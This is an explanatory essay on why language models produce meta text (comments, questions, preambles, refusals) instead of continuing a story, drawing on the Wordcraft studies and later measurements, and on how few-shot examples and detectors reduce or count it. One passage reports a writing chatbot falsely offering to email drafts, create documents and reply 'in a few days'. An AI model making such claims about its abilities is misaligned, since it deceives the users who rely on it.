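# Meta text in language model writing: why a model writes about a story instead of continuing it, and how few-shot examples reduce it

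## How language models continue a text

A language model is a computer program that writes by adding text to the end of the text it receives. *Wordcraft* (Coenen, Davis and colleagues, 2021), which describes an experimental story editor, reports what two models produced when given the opening sentence "An elderly man was sitting alone on a dark path." One, a language model at Google, continued with "He wasn't certain of which direction to go", and went on to describe the man's failing memory and weary legs. The other produced "I don't understand, could you explain?"

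The words about the man's direction are a continuation, meaning new text that follows the given text as part of the same work. The request for an explanation is meta text, a term from the Wordcraft paper. Meta text is output about the requested text, its author or the task when the user wanted only the text itself. It can also be praise for the story or an announcement that a continuation is coming. A model produces all of these by the same procedure that produces the next sentence of a story.

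### Predicting one token at a time

Models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens according to *From Tokens To Agents*, a plain-language guide for researchers (Barolo, 2026). For any text it receives, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

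The probability of a whole text is a product of these one-token predictions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers turn raw language models into assistants, gives the standard formula. For a text of n tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ it reads:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor is the probability that a text starts with x₁, the next is the probability that x₂ follows x₁, and so on up to the final token, whose probability depends on everything before it. The equation is the chain rule of probability and holds for any sequence. Each model has its own values for these probabilities, which come from training. Developers run the model over a vast body of documents and adjust its weights, the stored numbers that determine its predictions, so that the tokens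 people actually wrote get higher probabilities.

When someone hands the model a story to carry on, the first part of the text is already fixed. All the text that a model receives before it starts to write is its prompt. In the example above the prompt is the single sentence about the elderly man, though it could as well be three chapters, or one sentence with a request beside it. Call the prompt s and the new tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₘ. Only the later factors of the product still matter:

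P(y₁, y₂, …, yₘ | s) = P(y₁ | s) × P(y₂ | s, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | s, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Each new token joins the text on which the next prediction depends. An early token can therefore change the probabilities of everything after it. The loop runs until the model produces a special token that marks the end of a text, or until it reaches a length limit. (The continuations that Coenen and colleagues print break off in mid-sentence, presumably for the latter reason.)

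### Drawing a token

Turning a list of probabilities into text requires a rule for picking each token. The usual rule is sampling, a random draw in which each token's chance of being picked equals its probability.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with four candidate tokens, which are steps for a customer-support program. The same numbers can also illustrate a choice among "He", "The", "A" and "I" as the first word after "dark path." The model first computes raw scores for these candidates of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Raising the constant e to each score gives 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which add up to 19.125. Dividing each value by that sum gives the probabilities 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

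To draw a token, the program lays these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. "He" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.637, "The" from 0.637 to 0.839, "A" from 0.839 to 0.981, and "I" from 0.981 to 1. The program generates a random number in that range and picks the token whose stretch contains it. A draw of 0.41 gives "He" and a draw of 0.70 gives "The". In a thousand runs, about nineteen would begin with "I".

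Users of many models can change the probabilities before the draw. The best-known setting for this is temperature, and the program divides the raw scores by it before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a lower one favours the most likely word, and a higher one gives unlikely words more of a chance. Hydari and Iqbal also run the same four scores at two other settings. At 0.5, the probability of "He" rises from 0.637 to 0.869 and that of "I" falls to 0.001. At 2.0, "He" drops to 0.453, while "I" rises to 0.079, about four times its original probability. Barolo notes that some models, including GPT-5, no longer let users set the temperature.

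Other settings remove the least likely tokens from the list. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Coenen and colleagues used it with k = 40. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. With a total of 0.9, the toy case would keep "He", "The" and "A" and drop "I".

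Text can also be generated without chance by always taking the most probable token, a rule known as greedy decoding. This works poorly for stories. The 2019 paper found that methods which aim for the most probable text give bland or incoherent output, or get stuck in loops. Greedy decoding also doesn't guarantee a continuation. If the most probable tokens form a question about the story, every run will produce that question.

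### Many possible next texts

A model could produce an enormous number of texts after a given prompt. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences of twenty tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish with a negligible probability, but a great many are sensible, and each of those is improbable on its own. Suppose the model gives "looked" a probability of 0.10 after "He" and then gives "up" a probability of 0.30 (both figures are invented). The opening "He looked up" then has a probability of 0.637 × 0.10 × 0.30, or about 0.019, which is no more than the combined probability of all texts beginning with "I".

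*Multiversal views on language models* (2021), which describes an interface for writing with a model, treats the possible continuations of a text as a branching tree. In some places the model puts almost all the probability on one token, and forcing a different token produces incoherent text. Where the probability is spread over several tokens, the branches are more likely to be both coherent and different from one another. The end of a story's first sentence is plausibly one of these places, since so little has happened yet.

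Some of the branches at that point are not part of the story. A document might follow "An elderly man was sitting alone on a dark path." with what the man did next, a teacher's question about the mood of the sentence, a reader's comment, or a note in which the author explains where the idea came from. All of these are plausible, and the formula does not treat the next sentence of the story differently from the others.

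You can't always tell from the first word whether a model is continuing the story or writing about it. One continuation in the Wordcraft paper starts "I came to stand at the end of the path" and introduces a new narrator. Another, a request for an explanation, also starts with "I". A sampling setting that removed the word would have removed both.

The probability of getting meta text after a prompt s is thus a sum over a whole class of texts:

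P(meta text | s) = the sum of P(y | s) over every text y that is meta text

No one can list every output in that class, so in practice people estimate its total probability by sampling outputs and counting how many belong to it. Even a small total can matter. If it is 5 percent (again an invented figure), a writer who asks for ten candidates has about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one piece of meta text.

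A language model can give some probability to an astronomical number of texts and still put most of it on texts that resemble each other. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) took writing prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction and compared the human stories there with stories by ten models. They took one story as a reference and used an automated method to judge which of two others had the more similar narrative. When one of the two came from the same model as the reference, it was judged more similar in 80 to 90 percent of cases for most of the larger models, compared with 30.8 percent for human writers. Changing the temperature made little difference. All ten were chat models, so the result may not apply to models without chat training, but it shows that a large vocabulary does not guarantee varied stories.

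### The same sentence in a base model and a chat model

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in documents, as the formula describes. According to Barolo, it treats an instruction as more text to complete. A chat model is a base model that has gone through post-training, the later stages of training that make it reply to a user's messages. Researchers used to call such systems dialog models. In the opening example, a dialog model, Google's Meena, produced the request for an explanation. The continuation about the man's direction came from a general-purpose model of similar size without special training for dialog.

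Lambert shows the difference between a base model and a chat model with an unfinished sentence, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, completes it with George W. Bush, then adds the governor of Florida, a dated entry about an executive order, the word "search" followed by a colon, a convention on plant varieties and a calendar note on the year 2009. Lambert describes these additions as common internet metadata. The chat model, Tülu 3 405B, names Bush in a complete sentence, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

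Base models and chat models both continue a sequence of tokens, according to *Chat templates*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. The sequences differ because software puts the user's message into a chat template before the chat model receives it. A chat template is a set of fixed markers that identify which words are the user's and which are the model's.

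A base model receives the sentence about the elderly man alone, or perhaps after a token that marks the beginning of a text. Its first new token comes directly after "dark path." A chat model's sequence might start with a system message, in which the operator of the service describes how the model should behave. Then come a marker that opens the user's turn, the sentence about the elderly man, a marker that closes the user's turn, and usually a marker that opens the model's own turn. The model's first new token comes after all of these. In the notation used above, the base model draws from P(y | s), whereas the chat model draws from P(y | opening marker, s, closing marker, marker for the model's turn). Although s is the same in both, the chat model has to continue with a message from someone other than the user.

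Hugging Face warns that without the marker that opens the model's turn, a chat model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The markers vary between chat models, even between two made from the same base model, and a model that receives the wrong ones performs drastically worse.

A base model tends to continue a text, but it may still do so badly. D K and Hatzel tried the base version of one of their models, OLMo 3 7B, but left it out of the study because its stories were incoherent and repeatedly exceeded the word limit.

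### Examples, gaps and further training

Besides the story, a prompt can contain few-shot examples, which are worked cases of a task that the user places before the real input. Each example pairs an input with its desired output. One of the Wordcraft prompts contains a sentence about a tree's shadow, a request to describe the tree, and a description of an old oak. Three similar examples follow, the first about a car. The writer's own sentence comes last, with a request to describe the man in it, and the model writes the description. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented OpenAI's model GPT-3, uses the term "few-shot" only for cases in which the model's weights don't change. It calls a prompt with a single example one-shot, and a prompt with only an instruction zero-shot.

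Infilling means writing the missing words at a marked gap in a text. In one Wordcraft story, a man pulls "a sword" out of his jacket. The writer wanted an alternative, so the editor replaced those two words with a blank and prompted Meena for two new ones, and Meena generated "an amulet". The new words have to fit the text on both sides of the gap. Since these models write from left to right, the prompt has to contain both sides before the model begins.

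Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on examples of one task or style. A developer who wanted a model for ghost stories could collect several thousand passages from ghost stories, each with the sentence that follows it, and train the model to predict those sentences. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its effect persists even when a prompt contains no examples, whereas few-shot examples affect only the outputs that follow them in the same sequence. Barolo describes a common method called LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, so a developer could keep one set for ghost stories and another for comedies and switch between them on the same model.

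## The Wordcraft experiments

Coenen and colleagues built Wordcraft, a browser-based editor in which a writer and a language model can work on the same story. It opens on a blank page, with a short list of commands beside it that changes with what the writer is doing. At the end of a paragraph, the writer can ask for continuations and choose among several. The writer can also select a phrase and ask the model to replace it, add detail, or rewrite it in another tone. Writers can type their own requests too.

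Training a separate model for each command would have been expensive, so the team used one model for every command and varied the prompt. They chose Meena, which predicts the next turn of a conversation from the earlier turns, and tried the general-purpose model for comparison. When they gave Meena worked examples, they wrote them as a conversation between a story writer and an assistant. For the general-purpose model, they used a block of text with each input and each output on a new line.

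### Continuing the story

For continuation, the simplest command, the models were given only the sentence about the elderly man on the dark path. The general-purpose model continued the story in all three of its printed outputs, while Meena did so in none. Meena's outputs were the request for an explanation, the question "And this man you describe is me?", and a saying about paths and trails, credited to Ralph Waldo Emerson and followed by "Or something like that." Coenen and colleagues say that such replies might be reasonable for a dialog system but don't help anyone write a story.

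Their remedy was a wrapper, which is wording placed around the user's text to describe the text and the user's request. They put "Here is my story so far" before the sentence, set the sentence in quotation marks, and added "Give me the next sentence." All three outputs they print after this change are story text. In one, the man comes across an ancient willow in a clearing. In another, he sees a small figure lit from a distance. The third, "The moonlight glistened on the full, rounded moon", is poor writing but still story text. The team used no worked examples for this command.

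The wrapper labels the sentence as part of a story, marks where the story stops, and asks for something specific. Coenen and colleagues show results only for the complete wrapper, so it's unclear which of these changes made the difference.

### Filling a gap

A similar wrapper did not work as well for infilling. In the team's test story, the elderly man suddenly sees a white-tailed doe, and the next sentence is "It was beautiful." The writer wants other ideas for what happened, so the prompt has a blank in place of the words about the doe, followed by the request "Fill in the blank with 4 words."

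Coenen and colleagues print four outputs. "There was a blinding flash of light" fits the gap, though it has seven words. Another, in which an angel shows up to make friends, would also fit if it didn't go on to repeat "it was beautiful". The other two discuss the story or the task. One is a string of questions, including "Why does he need the four words?" The other begins with "I have no idea what this is for" and continues with approval of where the story is heading.

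Coenen and colleagues introduce the term "meta text" here. They apply it only to the string of questions, but it fits the other remark equally well.

To reduce meta text, the Wordcraft researchers wrote a new prompt with six worked examples of infilling. In the first, an elderly man looks down at his feet and realizes something, and the sentence after the blank describes a plain pine box. The requested length is ten words, and the answer, "he was holding a bright red box made of pine", has exactly ten. In the second, a figure with a sword runs up to the elderly man, who recognizes the young man as "his son". The writer's own story follows the sixth example in the same format.

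With this prompt, Meena produced "a deer appeared from the treeline", "an angel appeared, shining brightly", "the sun rose" and "the sky turned orange in color". Each fits between "Suddenly" and "It was beautiful", but none has the requested four words. When the team asked for twelve words, the two printed answers were longer, at nineteen and twenty words, but also missed the requested length, even though both of the examples shown in the paper match theirs.

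The examples may also have affected the content of the answers. One of the longer answers begins "his long lost son ran up to him" and later mentions the young man's face. The second worked example also includes a son, a young man and someone running up to the elderly man.

### How much the samples can show

Coenen and colleagues describe their comparison of the two models as small-scale and qualitative. They don't say how many outputs they sampled, how they chose which to print, or what share of all the outputs was meta text. Two of the four printed infills without examples are meta text, against none of the four that answer the same request with examples. The printed infills are probably not random draws, since authors tend to print samples that illustrate their point. Even if they were, chance could explain the difference. If the examples had no effect and two of the eight outputs were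 going to be meta text anyway, both would fall in the group without examples about 21 percent of the time (6 of the 28 possible placements).

The team did not run a controlled comparison either. They report that slight changes in a prompt's phrasing greatly changed the quality of the output, so a better-worded prompt might have fixed infilling without any examples. The paper prints no infills from the general-purpose model, so readers can compare the two models' outputs only on continuation. The team also found that fine-tuned models, even much smaller ones, tended to infill better than few-shot prompted models, and they pursued this result in a later study.

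The evidence is even weaker for the other two commands, elaboration and rewriting. Coenen and colleagues write that the four examples in the elaboration prompt, which starts with the tree's shadow, greatly improved Meena's performance. One of the printed elaborations describes the elderly man as short, with gray hair. The rewriting prompt had seven examples. Asked for a more humorous version of the opening sentence, Meena produced one in which a little fox runs up to the man and laughs at his outfit. None of the printed elaborations or rewrites is meta text, but the paper prints no outputs produced without the examples for comparison.

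### The case for a model that asks questions

The paper also includes one descriptive request without examples. The man is sitting on the path, a lightning bolt lights up the sky, and the writer asks for help describing his emotional state. All three printed outputs are about the request. In one, Meena doesn't understand what the writer is asking. Another is the question "Is it a happy lighting bolt?" (Meena's spelling), and the third is a question about what the man was doing before the lightning struck.

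These outputs are also meta text, but the Wordcraft team presents them as an advantage of using a dialog model. When a prompt is confusing, the model's question can show the writer what is missing, such as the mood of the scene or the events before it, and the writer can add that and try again. A nonsensical continuation shows only that the prompt failed, and the team's impression was that the general-purpose model produced these more often when a prompt was confusing. The team also notes that some requests call for a discussion. For example, a writer who asks how a character should resolve a conflict wants to talk it over with a partner, not receive more story text.

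This argument works best for writers who phrase their own requests. A writer who selects a few words and presses a button has not written the prompt, so a question among the possible replacements is a wasted suggestion. It's also unclear how well the questions identify what a prompt lacks. A happy lightning bolt is an odd thing to ask about, and most human readers would have understood the request. Coenen and colleagues did not test whether writers who answered such questions got better text.

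### A measurement from the rewriting command

Later in 2021, much of the same team published a study of rewriting, *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models* (Reif, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021). The study used two versions of LaMDA, a newer Google model. Google had trained one only to predict text, mostly from web documents, and had fine-tuned the other on conversations.

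Both versions could produce meta text. When asked for a more positive version of "that is an ugly dress", the dialog version might return "Sounds like you are a great writer!" and the version without dialog training might return "Here are more writing tips and tricks." So a model without dialog training can also produce meta text when the prompt contains an instruction. The general-purpose model in the Wordcraft paper had seemed free of this problem, but its printed outputs came from a prompt with only a story sentence and no instruction.

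Reif and colleagues also measured something close to meta text. They took 50 sentences from amateur stories on Reddit and asked the dialog version of the model for six kinds of rewrite, such as a more melodramatic one or one containing the word "balloon". Without examples, the model gave no valid response 25.4 percent of the time, or for roughly 76 of 300 outputs. With a prompt that showed a variety of other rewrites, this fell to 0.6 percent, or about two outputs.

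Not every invalid response was meta text. The worked examples had curly braces around each answer, and Reif and colleagues scored an output zero if it had no valid answer in braces. A good rewrite without braces would presumably have failed, as would "a good rewrite might be to say that the dress is pretty", which contains an answer inside a comment. Without examples, the model had no finished answer in braces to imitate, so part of the improvement from adding examples may come from formatting alone. The 25.4 percent is best read as an upper limit on how often the model produced meta text, assuming none appeared inside braces.

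### Wordcraft with LaMDA

The team then rebuilt Wordcraft on LaMDA. Ippolito's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Understanding the Limitations of Using Large Language Models for Text Generation*, prints the new prompts. They keep the conversational format and put braces around the answers. Each time a writer uses a command, Wordcraft picks examples at random from a small pool. The infilling prompt no longer specifies a number of words. It repeats the sentence that contains the gap and requests a phrase.

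One new command deliberately produces text about the story by suggesting requests that the writer could make next. Its prompt has seven examples. In the first, a passage about a vanished king of crystalline frog people is followed by the suggestion "Tell me more about the frog people." Examples can evidently steer a model towards writing about a story as well as away from it.

For *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (2022), Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues gave this version to 13 professional writers for eight weeks. Each wrote a story of 1,000 to 1,500 words, kept a journal and gave two interviews. The writers complained about bland prose, clichés and suggestions that ignored a requested format. The paper does not mention meta text from the writing commands. The writers answered journal questions about what frustrated them and what the tool failed at, so a frequent problem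 would probably have come up. An occasional one might not have, because each command offered several suggestions and a writer could skip the bad ones.

The worked examples also caused problems. Several contained the name Sarah, and Wordcraft suggested a character called Sarah for every participant's story. Length was another problem, because this version of LaMDA could handle only 1,024 tokens at a time. When the story and examples together exceeded that limit, the editor cut some of the examples or part of the story. With a long story, the model could therefore lose the examples that kept it on task. Ippolito and colleagues don't say whether meta text returned when that happened.

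The open-source version of Wordcraft from Coenen and colleagues runs on Google's Gemini models and still builds its prompts from worked examples, which users can edit to suit a style or genre.

### A separate place to talk

The LaMDA version also had a chatbot alongside the writing commands. Google Research, in its account of the project with the professional writers, describes the chatbot as a place for "unstructured conversation about the story being written". This addresses a problem in the 2021 paper, where meta text was sometimes unwanted and sometimes helpful. A question like "What's the conflict?" is reasonable in a chat window, though useless as a replacement for four missing words. With the chat available for commentary, the prompts for the other commands can be designed to produce only story text.

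Ippolito's thesis describes an earlier study that included such a chatbot. Twenty-five hobbyists each wrote three short stories, with ten minutes for each. They wrote one with the full editor, one with an editor that offered only continuation, and one in a plain editor next to the chatbot. They sent the chatbot an average of 6.3 messages per story, and one participant praised its "good probing questions", but they rated the full editor as more helpful (p = 0.0134). The study didn't test the same writing commands with and without a chatbot, so it can't show how much a chatbot adds to them. It also provides little evidence about infilling, the task that gave rise to the term meta text, because the hobbyists used that command only four times and accepted none of its suggestions.

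The professional writers disagreed about the chatbot. Nelly Geraldine Garcia-Rosas called it an amazing tool for brainstorming. Wole Talabi wanted to ask it which paragraph of a story was the most interesting, but found it too inaccurate to be much help and lost time working out how to phrase questions. Diana Hamilton avoided it because of the "pretense of talking with someone". Those who liked it for early ideas found it less useful once a story had taken shape, because its suggestions took little account of what they had already written.

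Some of the chatbot's replies were also false. It offered to email one writer a draft and to create a Google Doc for another, and it told Ken Liu that it would get back to him "in a few days". It could do none of these things, because it could only produce text.

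## What counts as meta text and how it is counted

The same sentence can be a good answer to one request and meta text after another, so a definition has to cover the request as well as the words. Words in a model's output are meta text when they meet two conditions:

- The subject condition: the words are about the requested text, its author or the task, and they come from outside the work.
- The request condition: the user asked for the text alone.

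The subject condition follows Coenen and colleagues' distinction between talking about a story and writing it. The request condition excludes commentary that somebody asked for, such as an editor's notes on a draft.

Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) give a test for what is "outside the work" in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*. They built an art installation in which a small chat model, Llama 3.2 3B, continues Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*, with its own output fed back to it as input. The story often breaks down, so they sorted the breakdowns by type and had a model check the sorting. They told that model to consider "whether the voice comes from outside the story". An essay-like passage counts as outside the story only if it has no source inside it, such as a character who speaks or thinks the passage.

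Users often don't say whether they want only story text. The prompt for the *Typhoon* model does, ending with "Output ONLY story prose". An editor button that puts the output straight into the document also makes this clear. A message such as "Can you help with my next scene?" doesn't, and the writer may have wanted a reply that starts with a question.

The definition applies to words, so one output can contain eight words of meta text and eight hundred words of story. The simplest rule for counting outputs is to include every output that contains any meta text, and to note separately how many leave the writer with nothing usable. The separate count is needed because a writer can easily delete a preamble and use the rest, but can't use an output that asks a question instead of writing the scene.

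### Six forms

Some of the examples below come from *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026), in which 23 model versions rewrote scientific abstracts.

| Form | Example | Where the example comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Question to the writer | "What's the story about?" | Coenen and colleagues |
| Verdict | "I apologize for the inconsistencies in my previous responses." | Wei and colleagues |
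| Preamble | "Here is a rewritten version:" | Nakajima and Mizuno |
| Synopsis in place of a scene | "The old man meets an angel and learns to forgive his son." | Invented |
| Closing note | "(248 words)" | Nakajima and Mizuno |
| Reader comment | "Loved this chapter! When is the next one?" | Invented |

A verdict can concern the user's writing or the model's own. A passage can also combine several forms. The apology in the table is a verdict, followed by a preamble that promises to resume the story of "Captain MacWhirre" (Conrad spells it "MacWhirr"), and then by a piece of story in which the captain appears on the quarterdeck.

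Notes can also appear in the middle of an output. In another *Typhoon* passage, the model writes that the story "continues without pause" because a certain phrase occurs several times, and that it may need editing. The story then resumes with Captain MacWhirr emerging from the water. A program that trims only the last lines of an output would leave this note in place.

The synopsis is the hardest form to recognize, because fiction also summarizes. "He waited forty years, and then the rain stopped" covers decades in nine words and is still narration. The example in the table instead describes a scene that the model has not written. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to get more varied outputs from a model, tests a method that asks for several stories in a single reply. When the prompt stated no length, models returned single-sentence snippets instead of full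 stories, so the researchers added a target of 400 words. Some of these snippets may just be short narration, so it seems best to count a snippet as meta text only when it describes a story, and to record the rest as too short.

### Refusals, drift, repetition and lapses of character

A refusal literally meets both conditions for meta text. In the middle of a sea story, the *Typhoon* model wrote "I cannot fulfill your request to physically injure someone", which is about the task, when the prompt had asked only for story prose. Refusals should still be counted separately because developers train chat models to decline some kinds of content, and describing the desired format more clearly does little to change that. One can distinguish refusals from other meta text by imagining that the writer replies. A question like "Could you explain?" should disappear once the writer has explained, but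 a refusal usually remains.

Studies differ on whether to count refusals with other meta text. Wei and colleagues group them with commentary and apologies as "assistant behavior". Nakajima and Mizuno searched for them separately, as outputs of fewer than forty words containing a phrase such as "I cannot", and found none in 92,000 requests. The two studies' rates are comparable only if refusals are counted the same way in both.

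Topic drift means the model writes the wrong story. In one *Typhoon* run, two characters called Kael and Lyra replace the crew and exchange a worried glance beneath twin moons. In an example of repetition, the sentence "Soft breeze blows across the deck of the launch" appears three times in a row. Neither passage is about the text or the task, so both fail the subject condition. The failures can overlap, as when a model repeats a refusal.

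Counting these failures together gives misleading totals. When the researchers controlled the *Typhoon* model by prompting alone, an automated judge marked 44 percent of its passages as degenerate, their word for any breakdown of the story. That figure far overstates the rate of meta text. Drift was common under every method they tried, but assistant behaviour appeared almost only when they also altered the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to make the prose calmer or stormier.

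A lapse of character depends on who seems to be speaking, whereas text counts as meta text because of what it is about. Suppose a user asks a model playing a ship's captain whether it will rain tomorrow. If the model replies, "I don't have access to live weather data," it has lapsed into the assistant's voice, but the reply isn't meta text because it isn't about the scene or its writing. If the captain broke off to ask whether the user likes the scene, that would be both a lapse and meta text. In the *Typhoon* samples, the model expresses relief that a server problem is over and then writes, "Please provide me with your choice of action." The remark about the server is only a lapse, but the request is also meta text because the model is asking the user how to proceed.

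### Testing the definition on odd stories

Metafiction is fiction that discusses its own writing. Suppose a writer's draft begins, "I have tried four times to start this story, and each time the old man refuses to stand up." The sentence mentions the text, its author and the task, but the "I" is a narrator and part of the work. An output in which the narrator goes on complaining about the old man is therefore a continuation. The same sentence would be meta text after three chapters of plain third-person narration, so a person or program that sees only the output cannot tell which it is. The judging models in the *Typhoon* study saw each passage in isolation, which works for a conventional sea story but would not work for this draft.

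Narrators also address their readers, so whether a sentence addressed to "you" is meta text depends on whom "you" refers to. In "You will have met men like him," it is anyone who might read the finished book, while in "You may want to change his name," it is only the person writing it. Wei and colleagues count every address to the reader as assistant behaviour, along with first-person narration outside dialogue and letters. This suits their experiment, because their prompt required third-person prose and forbade addressing the reader, but it would not suit most others. When they removed the rules about perspective from the prompt, 41.6 percent of passages contained first-person narration, compared with 10.9 percent under the full prompt. By their labels, all of those passages would count as assistant behaviour, although a sailor telling his own story is ordinary fiction.

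A story told as forum posts can contain lines that look like reader comments. One poster writes, "Went back to the path. He's still sitting there." Another replies, "Pics or it didn't happen." Both posters are characters, so neither line is meta text. "Loved this chapter!" at the end of the thread is harder to classify. If the posters all believe that the man on the path is real, the comment presumably comes from outside the story, which makes it meta text, but it's part of the story if the writer asked for a thread about an amateur novelist.

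A user would welcome some notes from the model. In a prompt from *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025), the model must write a set of simple English sentences between two tags. It may explain its choices, but must put "NOTHING except the sentence text" inside the tags. The request condition therefore holds only inside the tags, so an explanation counts as meta text there and as permitted commentary elsewhere.

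Without such a rule, a useful note can still be meta text. Suppose a writer presses a button for the next paragraph, and the model continues the chapter but adds a note that the doe was brown in an earlier scene and is now white. That warning meets both conditions. The definition only identifies meta text. Whether to suppress it is a separate decision, and a tool might do better to show a warning like this one in the margin.

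### Asking for commentary and getting a story

The mismatch also occurs in reverse, when a user asks for comments on a story and the model writes another story. *Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025), a study of writing feedback, allowed for this. The researchers made three damaged versions of each of 326 short stories by swapping two sentences, deleting one, or translating the story into German and back ten times. Eight models gave feedback on the originals and the damaged versions, and three human raters judged each of 1,920 outputs.

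Raters first judged whether the output gave feedback on a story "without changing to unrelated topics or adding new stories" or commenting on additional texts. They could answer yes, that the output gave feedback and then added something unrequested, or that it gave no feedback. On a scale from 0 to 1, outputs averaged 0.919 when the prompt had no examples and 0.982 when it had two worked examples. The standard errors were 0.01 or less, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

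The scoring gives zero only to outputs with no feedback, and the share of such outputs fell from about 8 percent to about 2 percent. These figures don't show how often a model wrote a new story, because feedback followed by an unrequested story still gets full marks, and an output with no feedback isn't necessarily a story. When Bloomz 176B, one of the older open models, had to find the single problem in a story without seeing any examples, its answers averaged 17 characters, which is hardly enough for a story.

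Bloomz 176B and Bloomz 7B account for roughly 85 percent of the shortfall on this question. They averaged 0.792 and 0.874, while the other six models all scored at least 0.98. The worked examples may therefore have mainly helped weak models. But they also made the feedback less specific to the story (0.804, down from 0.849), and Rashkin and colleagues noticed that models often repeated the comments from the examples.

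Agreement between raters indicates how reliable human counts are. On the question about valid feedback, the average similarity between two raters' answers was 0.95, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.49. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Nearly all outputs were plainly feedback, so raters agreed on most of them almost automatically, and correcting for chance gave more weight to their disagreements over the few doubtful ones. Counts of meta text are likely to have the same problem when meta text is rare.

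### Counting with a list of phrases

The easiest automatic method is to search for telltale wording. Nakajima and Mizuno needed clean text for a study of AI detectors. They had each model version reduce 4,000 abstracts published before ChatGPT to bullet points, then expand each set of points into a new abstract. The expansion prompt ends by telling the model to output "only the abstract itself", so the request condition clearly holds.

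Their program checks whether each output starts with a phrase from a fixed list. The list includes "Sure,", "Certainly,", "Of course,", "Below is", "I'd be happy", "As requested", "As an AI", and "Here is a rewritten version" and its close variants. If the output matches, the program searches the first 200 characters for a colon immediately followed by a line break and deletes everything up to that colon. If there is no such colon, it deletes everything up to the first line break in those 200 characters. If there is no line break either, it deletes nothing. Separate rules remove rows of hyphens at the start or end of the output, a word count in brackets at the end, and any opening that starts with "Here is", "Here's" or "Here are" and runs to a colon in the first line.

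The program edited 222 of the 3,998 usable rewrites by Llama 3.1, or 5.6 percent. It edited 88 by Llama 4 Maverick, 35 by Qwen3 and 4 by Qwen3.8. It made no edits to rewrites by the other 19 versions, including all 14 from OpenAI. In total, it edited 349 of 91,953 rewrites. All four versions with edits have openly available weights, but so do several with none. Llama 3.3, which came between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, had no edits, so a model's rate does not reliably predict its successor's.

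These are counts of edits, and they can differ from counts of meta text in both directions. A row of hyphens isn't about anything, yet removing one counts as an edit. For a larger error, imagine the same program at work on fiction, with a story that begins like this:

> Sure, I knew the old man. Everyone on that path did.
>
> He never spoke to us.

The opening matches "Sure,". It has no colon before a line break, so the program uses the first line break instead, which comes well within 200 characters. The program deletes the narrator's first two sentences and records an instance of conversational text. This false alarm would rarely happen with scientific abstracts, since few begin with "Sure,", so a phrase list that works for one kind of text may need revision for another.

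The program would miss "What a haunting opening!" at the start of an output that then continues the story, because nothing in that output matches a rule. The printed list has "Sure" with a comma, so an output that starts with "Sure!" would also pass unless another rule matched it. At the end of an output, the program would remove "(248 words)" but keep "Would you like me to continue?" The zeros for 19 versions therefore mean only that none of their rewrites triggered a rule. That is fairly good evidence of clean output for abstracts, where praise and questions are presumably rare, but it would be weaker evidence for stories.

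### Counting with a model as judge

A language model can read for meaning, so it can recognize praise that isn't on any list. What it counts depends on its instructions. Geng and colleagues used a model, Qwen3.6-27B, to describe stories by genre, setting and six other features. They instructed the model to first judge whether each text is a complete short story, and to answer no for a synopsis of one or two sentences, a bare outline, a refusal, garbled output, or anything else that is not "a real written-out narrative".

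This check catches outputs in which meta text has replaced the story. It gives a false alarm when the user wanted only a small piece of a story. In the Wordcraft experiments, a request for the next sentence produced a sentence about an old willow in a clearing. That was a good continuation, but a judge that follows the instructions should reject it because it isn't a complete short story. The judge receives only the output, not the request, so it can't apply the request condition.

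The judge can also miss meta text. An output that begins "Here's a funny story about three cats!", tells the story in full, and ends by offering a sequel would pass because it contains an actual story. The judge that scores quality in the same study would also ignore the offer, under instructions from an existing creative-writing benchmark to disregard comments a model adds after a piece ends. A third judge, for general chat, must not penalize extra explanation that the user didn't forbid. These choices are sensible for a study of variety and quality, but they mean that high scores from such judges are not evidence that a model's outputs are free of meta text.

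The judge in the *Typhoon* study comes much closer to counting meta text. One call to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite decides whether a passage is degenerate. Another call assigns labels, quotes the words that justify them, and can overturn the earlier decision. The labels include commentary on the text as a text, criticism of the model's own writing, and refusal. Wei and colleagues ran the judge on about 144,000 passages.

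They then had Claude Sonnet 5 check 500 passages that the judge had labelled as assistant behaviour against a written description of the class. It rejected 79, or about one in six. If those rejections were right, a raw count from the first judge would be too high by nearly a fifth (500 flags for 421 real cases). Claude Sonnet 5 also rejected 140 of 501 supposedly clean passages, but a misspelled name or a scene on land was enough for rejection, so the number of comments the first judge missed is unknown.

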